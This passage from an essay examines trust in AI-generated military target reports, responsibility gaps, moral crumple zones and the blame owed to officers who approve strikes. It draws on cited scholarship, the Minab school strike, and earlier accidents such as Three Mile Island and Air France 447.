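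An analyst who invents an intercept can lose their career, and fear of that encourages care. A model has no equivalent fear, though training could partly replace the incentive, since a developer can penalise wrong answers. Training can't, however, give the victims anyone to hold to account. Even if the supplier paid damages, the model itself would lose nothing.

Commanders trust radar, even though nobody can question or punish it, because engineers have measured how it performs under known conditions. They could come to trust a language model in the same way for a narrow task, such as copying coordinates. This is much harder when they ask it to summarise everything known about a building, because the material differs each time.

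One conclusion is that a commander may rely on a tested model as they would on any other tested source. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. In the same article, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain, which he considers a continuation of earlier automation, from AI that controls it.

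The opposite conclusion is that people should trust a model's report less than an analyst's, even if both have been equally accurate. Daitzman, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, accepts that commanders have always acted on partial intelligence. He thinks generative AI adds a new danger because it can make a guess look like an assessment and shape the evidence before anyone decides.

A confident human can do that too, so fluency alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Relying on a model seems defensible when the staff has tested it on the same kind of claim and the reviewer can open the model's sources. Otherwise, Daitzman's caution is the better guide, because the officer can't tell whether a well-written sentence is well founded.

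### The responsibility gap

A model can't be held responsible for a false report, and some philosophers fear that nobody will be. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why it happened. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody was in a position to prevent it.

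Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that gaps in responsibility make negligence more likely, leave victims without compensation or recognition, and reduce the chance that anyone will fix the problem. They describe two conditions meant to prevent these gaps. The "tracking" condition requires a system's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons. A model fails this condition if it calls a building a workshop only because the analyst's question did. The "tracing" condition requires identifiable people who understand the system well enough to be responsible for its use. An officer who doesn't know that models drop words like "may have" doesn't meet it.

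*Principles into Practice*, a set of cards on military ethics, rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. It compares the user of a system with the handler of a police dog. The handler has done nothing wrong if a well-trained dog reacts badly to something unforeseeable, but may be entirely responsible if the problem was predictable or the training was poor. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, takes a middle position, accepting gaps in accountability and active responsibility but not in culpability.

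The Minab strike fits this middle position fairly well. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it resulted from an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years. Several people therefore probably deserve some blame, though perhaps nobody deserves blame that seems proportionate to the number of dead children. The analyst's remark about the walls never reached the commanders, who had the power to stop the strike.

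The failure to explain the strike publicly has a simpler cause, secrecy, which better software would not fix. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump said on Fox News in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the strike. The investigating officer had submitted a report three months earlier.

Software can create a gap in accountability if nobody can reconstruct what it did. Abbink and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, warn that opaque systems can hide the roles of the many people who contributed to a failure. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. For the sample file, such a log would show whether the informant's words were on the officer's screen.

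People can also blame the software too readily. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the Minab school as a target. Officials have since traced the error to an old database entry that people had failed to correct. Anyone who accepted the April account would have overlooked those people.

### The moral crumple zone

The human nearest the system can also take more than a fair share of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

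One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident.

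Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

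Elish explains that regulators judge an autopilot to have worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under such a rule, only the pilot can fail after the handover. The same reasoning would suit a supplier of targeting software. If the software's function ends when the file reaches an officer, every false claim that gets through counts as the officer's mistake.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered nothing. The manufacturer took the blame, partly because the technicians couldn't have known and partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity. An officer who can open some of the sources may therefore be more exposed to unfair blame than one who can open none, because critics can always point to one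 the officer didn't open.

The idea can excuse too much if people apply it to everyone who approves a strike. It fits a junior reviewer with 20 seconds for each name much better than a commander who can postpone the attack. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) observes that the nearest operator is often not the most culpable person, but also serves as a last safeguard against harm.

### When the approver deserves blame

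According to Devitt (2022) in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, we may morally blame someone only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. A misinformed person is not blameworthy unless their own actions kept them from learning the facts.

Suppose an officer has an hour and a working link to the informant's report, but approves the sample file without opening the report. The officer could have found the error in claim 1 and is to blame for missing it. An officer who reads every source, asks for a recent picture and has good reason to believe the false reply deserves much less blame, even though the clinic's patients die in both cases.

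Suppose the officer knows that 86 seconds is too short for any real check and signs anyway. The signature leads others to believe that somebody has checked the file. Misleading them is wrong even if every claim in the file turns out to be true. The officer could write "not checked against the sources" beside the signature so that the next person knows. This takes a few seconds, though the officer would need some courage to do it in a headquarters that punishes delay.

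If superiors set the 86 seconds, they deserve most of the blame. Devitt calls people in the officer's position "cooked", to distinguish them from soldiers who are bad or who have lost their reason. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries blame individuals for civilian deaths that the militaries' own rules and procedures made foreseeable. But blame isn't a fixed quantity, so blaming superiors more doesn't require blaming the officer less. An officer who knew that the review was empty is still partly to blame.

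Some Central Command staff reportedly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence. Their blame depends on what their superiors had told them about the software and how easily they could have asked. The commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence are harder to excuse, because they had the warning.

### If AI harmed fewer civilians

Devitt also thinks that well-designed teams of humans and AI could help protect civilians, though this depends largely on what developers prioritise. If engineers spend most of their time training software to recognise military targets and little on schools and clinics, the software will be worse at recognising the places an army must avoid.

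If AI-assisted targeting did harm fewer civilians, a government that refused to use it would be accepting additional deaths and would need a good reason. The need to hold someone responsible would not be enough, since an army can use the software and still name someone to answer for the strike. Concern for dignity might be enough, but its defenders would have to explain why it outweighed the lives lost. The case for using the software would also fail if the army carried out so many more strikes that total civilian harm did not fall.

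Küsters and Conradie reply that there is no evidence of such a reduction and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. The public record supports the first claim better than the second. Their paper relies on reported errors and civilian deaths, and has no matched set of strikes planned without AI for comparison.

A fair comparison would need many strikes. Suppose that 10 per cent of strikes made without AI harm civilians. Researchers would need about 3,200 strikes with AI and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 8 per cent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. To detect a fall to 5 per cent, they would need about 430 of each. The Iran campaign was large enough, but Maven was so central to it that there may be too few strikes without AI to compare.

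The researchers would also have to count the victims independently. A staff that believed nobody lived near the building could easily record no civilian deaths there, so its worst mistakes might look like successes. The comparison should include staffs that use software to find evidence but have people write the files. Comparing the AI with staffs that carry printouts between terminals would make it look better than it should, since nobody is proposing a return to that method.

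Such a study might even show that the software did better without a human reviewer. If safety were the only purpose, the army should remove the reviewer. Anyone who wanted to keep one would have to argue on grounds of responsibility or respect, and admit that the reviewer made targeting less safe.

### When every fact is right

Even a perfectly accurate file would not settle whether to strike. In Summers's War on the Rocks example, the commander in secret ceasefire talks is responsible for scores of coalition deaths, and the expected civilian harm from a strike is within legal limits. But the channel for the talks took months to set up, and a strike would almost certainly end them. The commander then prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

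A reviewer could confirm every fact and still not know what to do. Summers argues that no algorithm can resolve the choice, because somebody has to weigh values that have no common measure and accept accountability for the result. He allows that AI may one day weigh such values better than people do. If so, the case for a human decision would rest more on accountability than on the quality of the choice.

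The decision-maker also has to do both tasks in the same limited time. If software reliably confirmed the man's identity, the decision-maker could spend the remaining time on the ceasefire. But if the software misidentified him, the decision-maker would spend that time thinking about a man who wasn't there.

A good decision also depends on facts that a target file may not contain. Perhaps only a few diplomats know about the talks, and the model can't search their messages. An officer who checked every claim in the file would then see a lawful target about to escape and no reason to wait.
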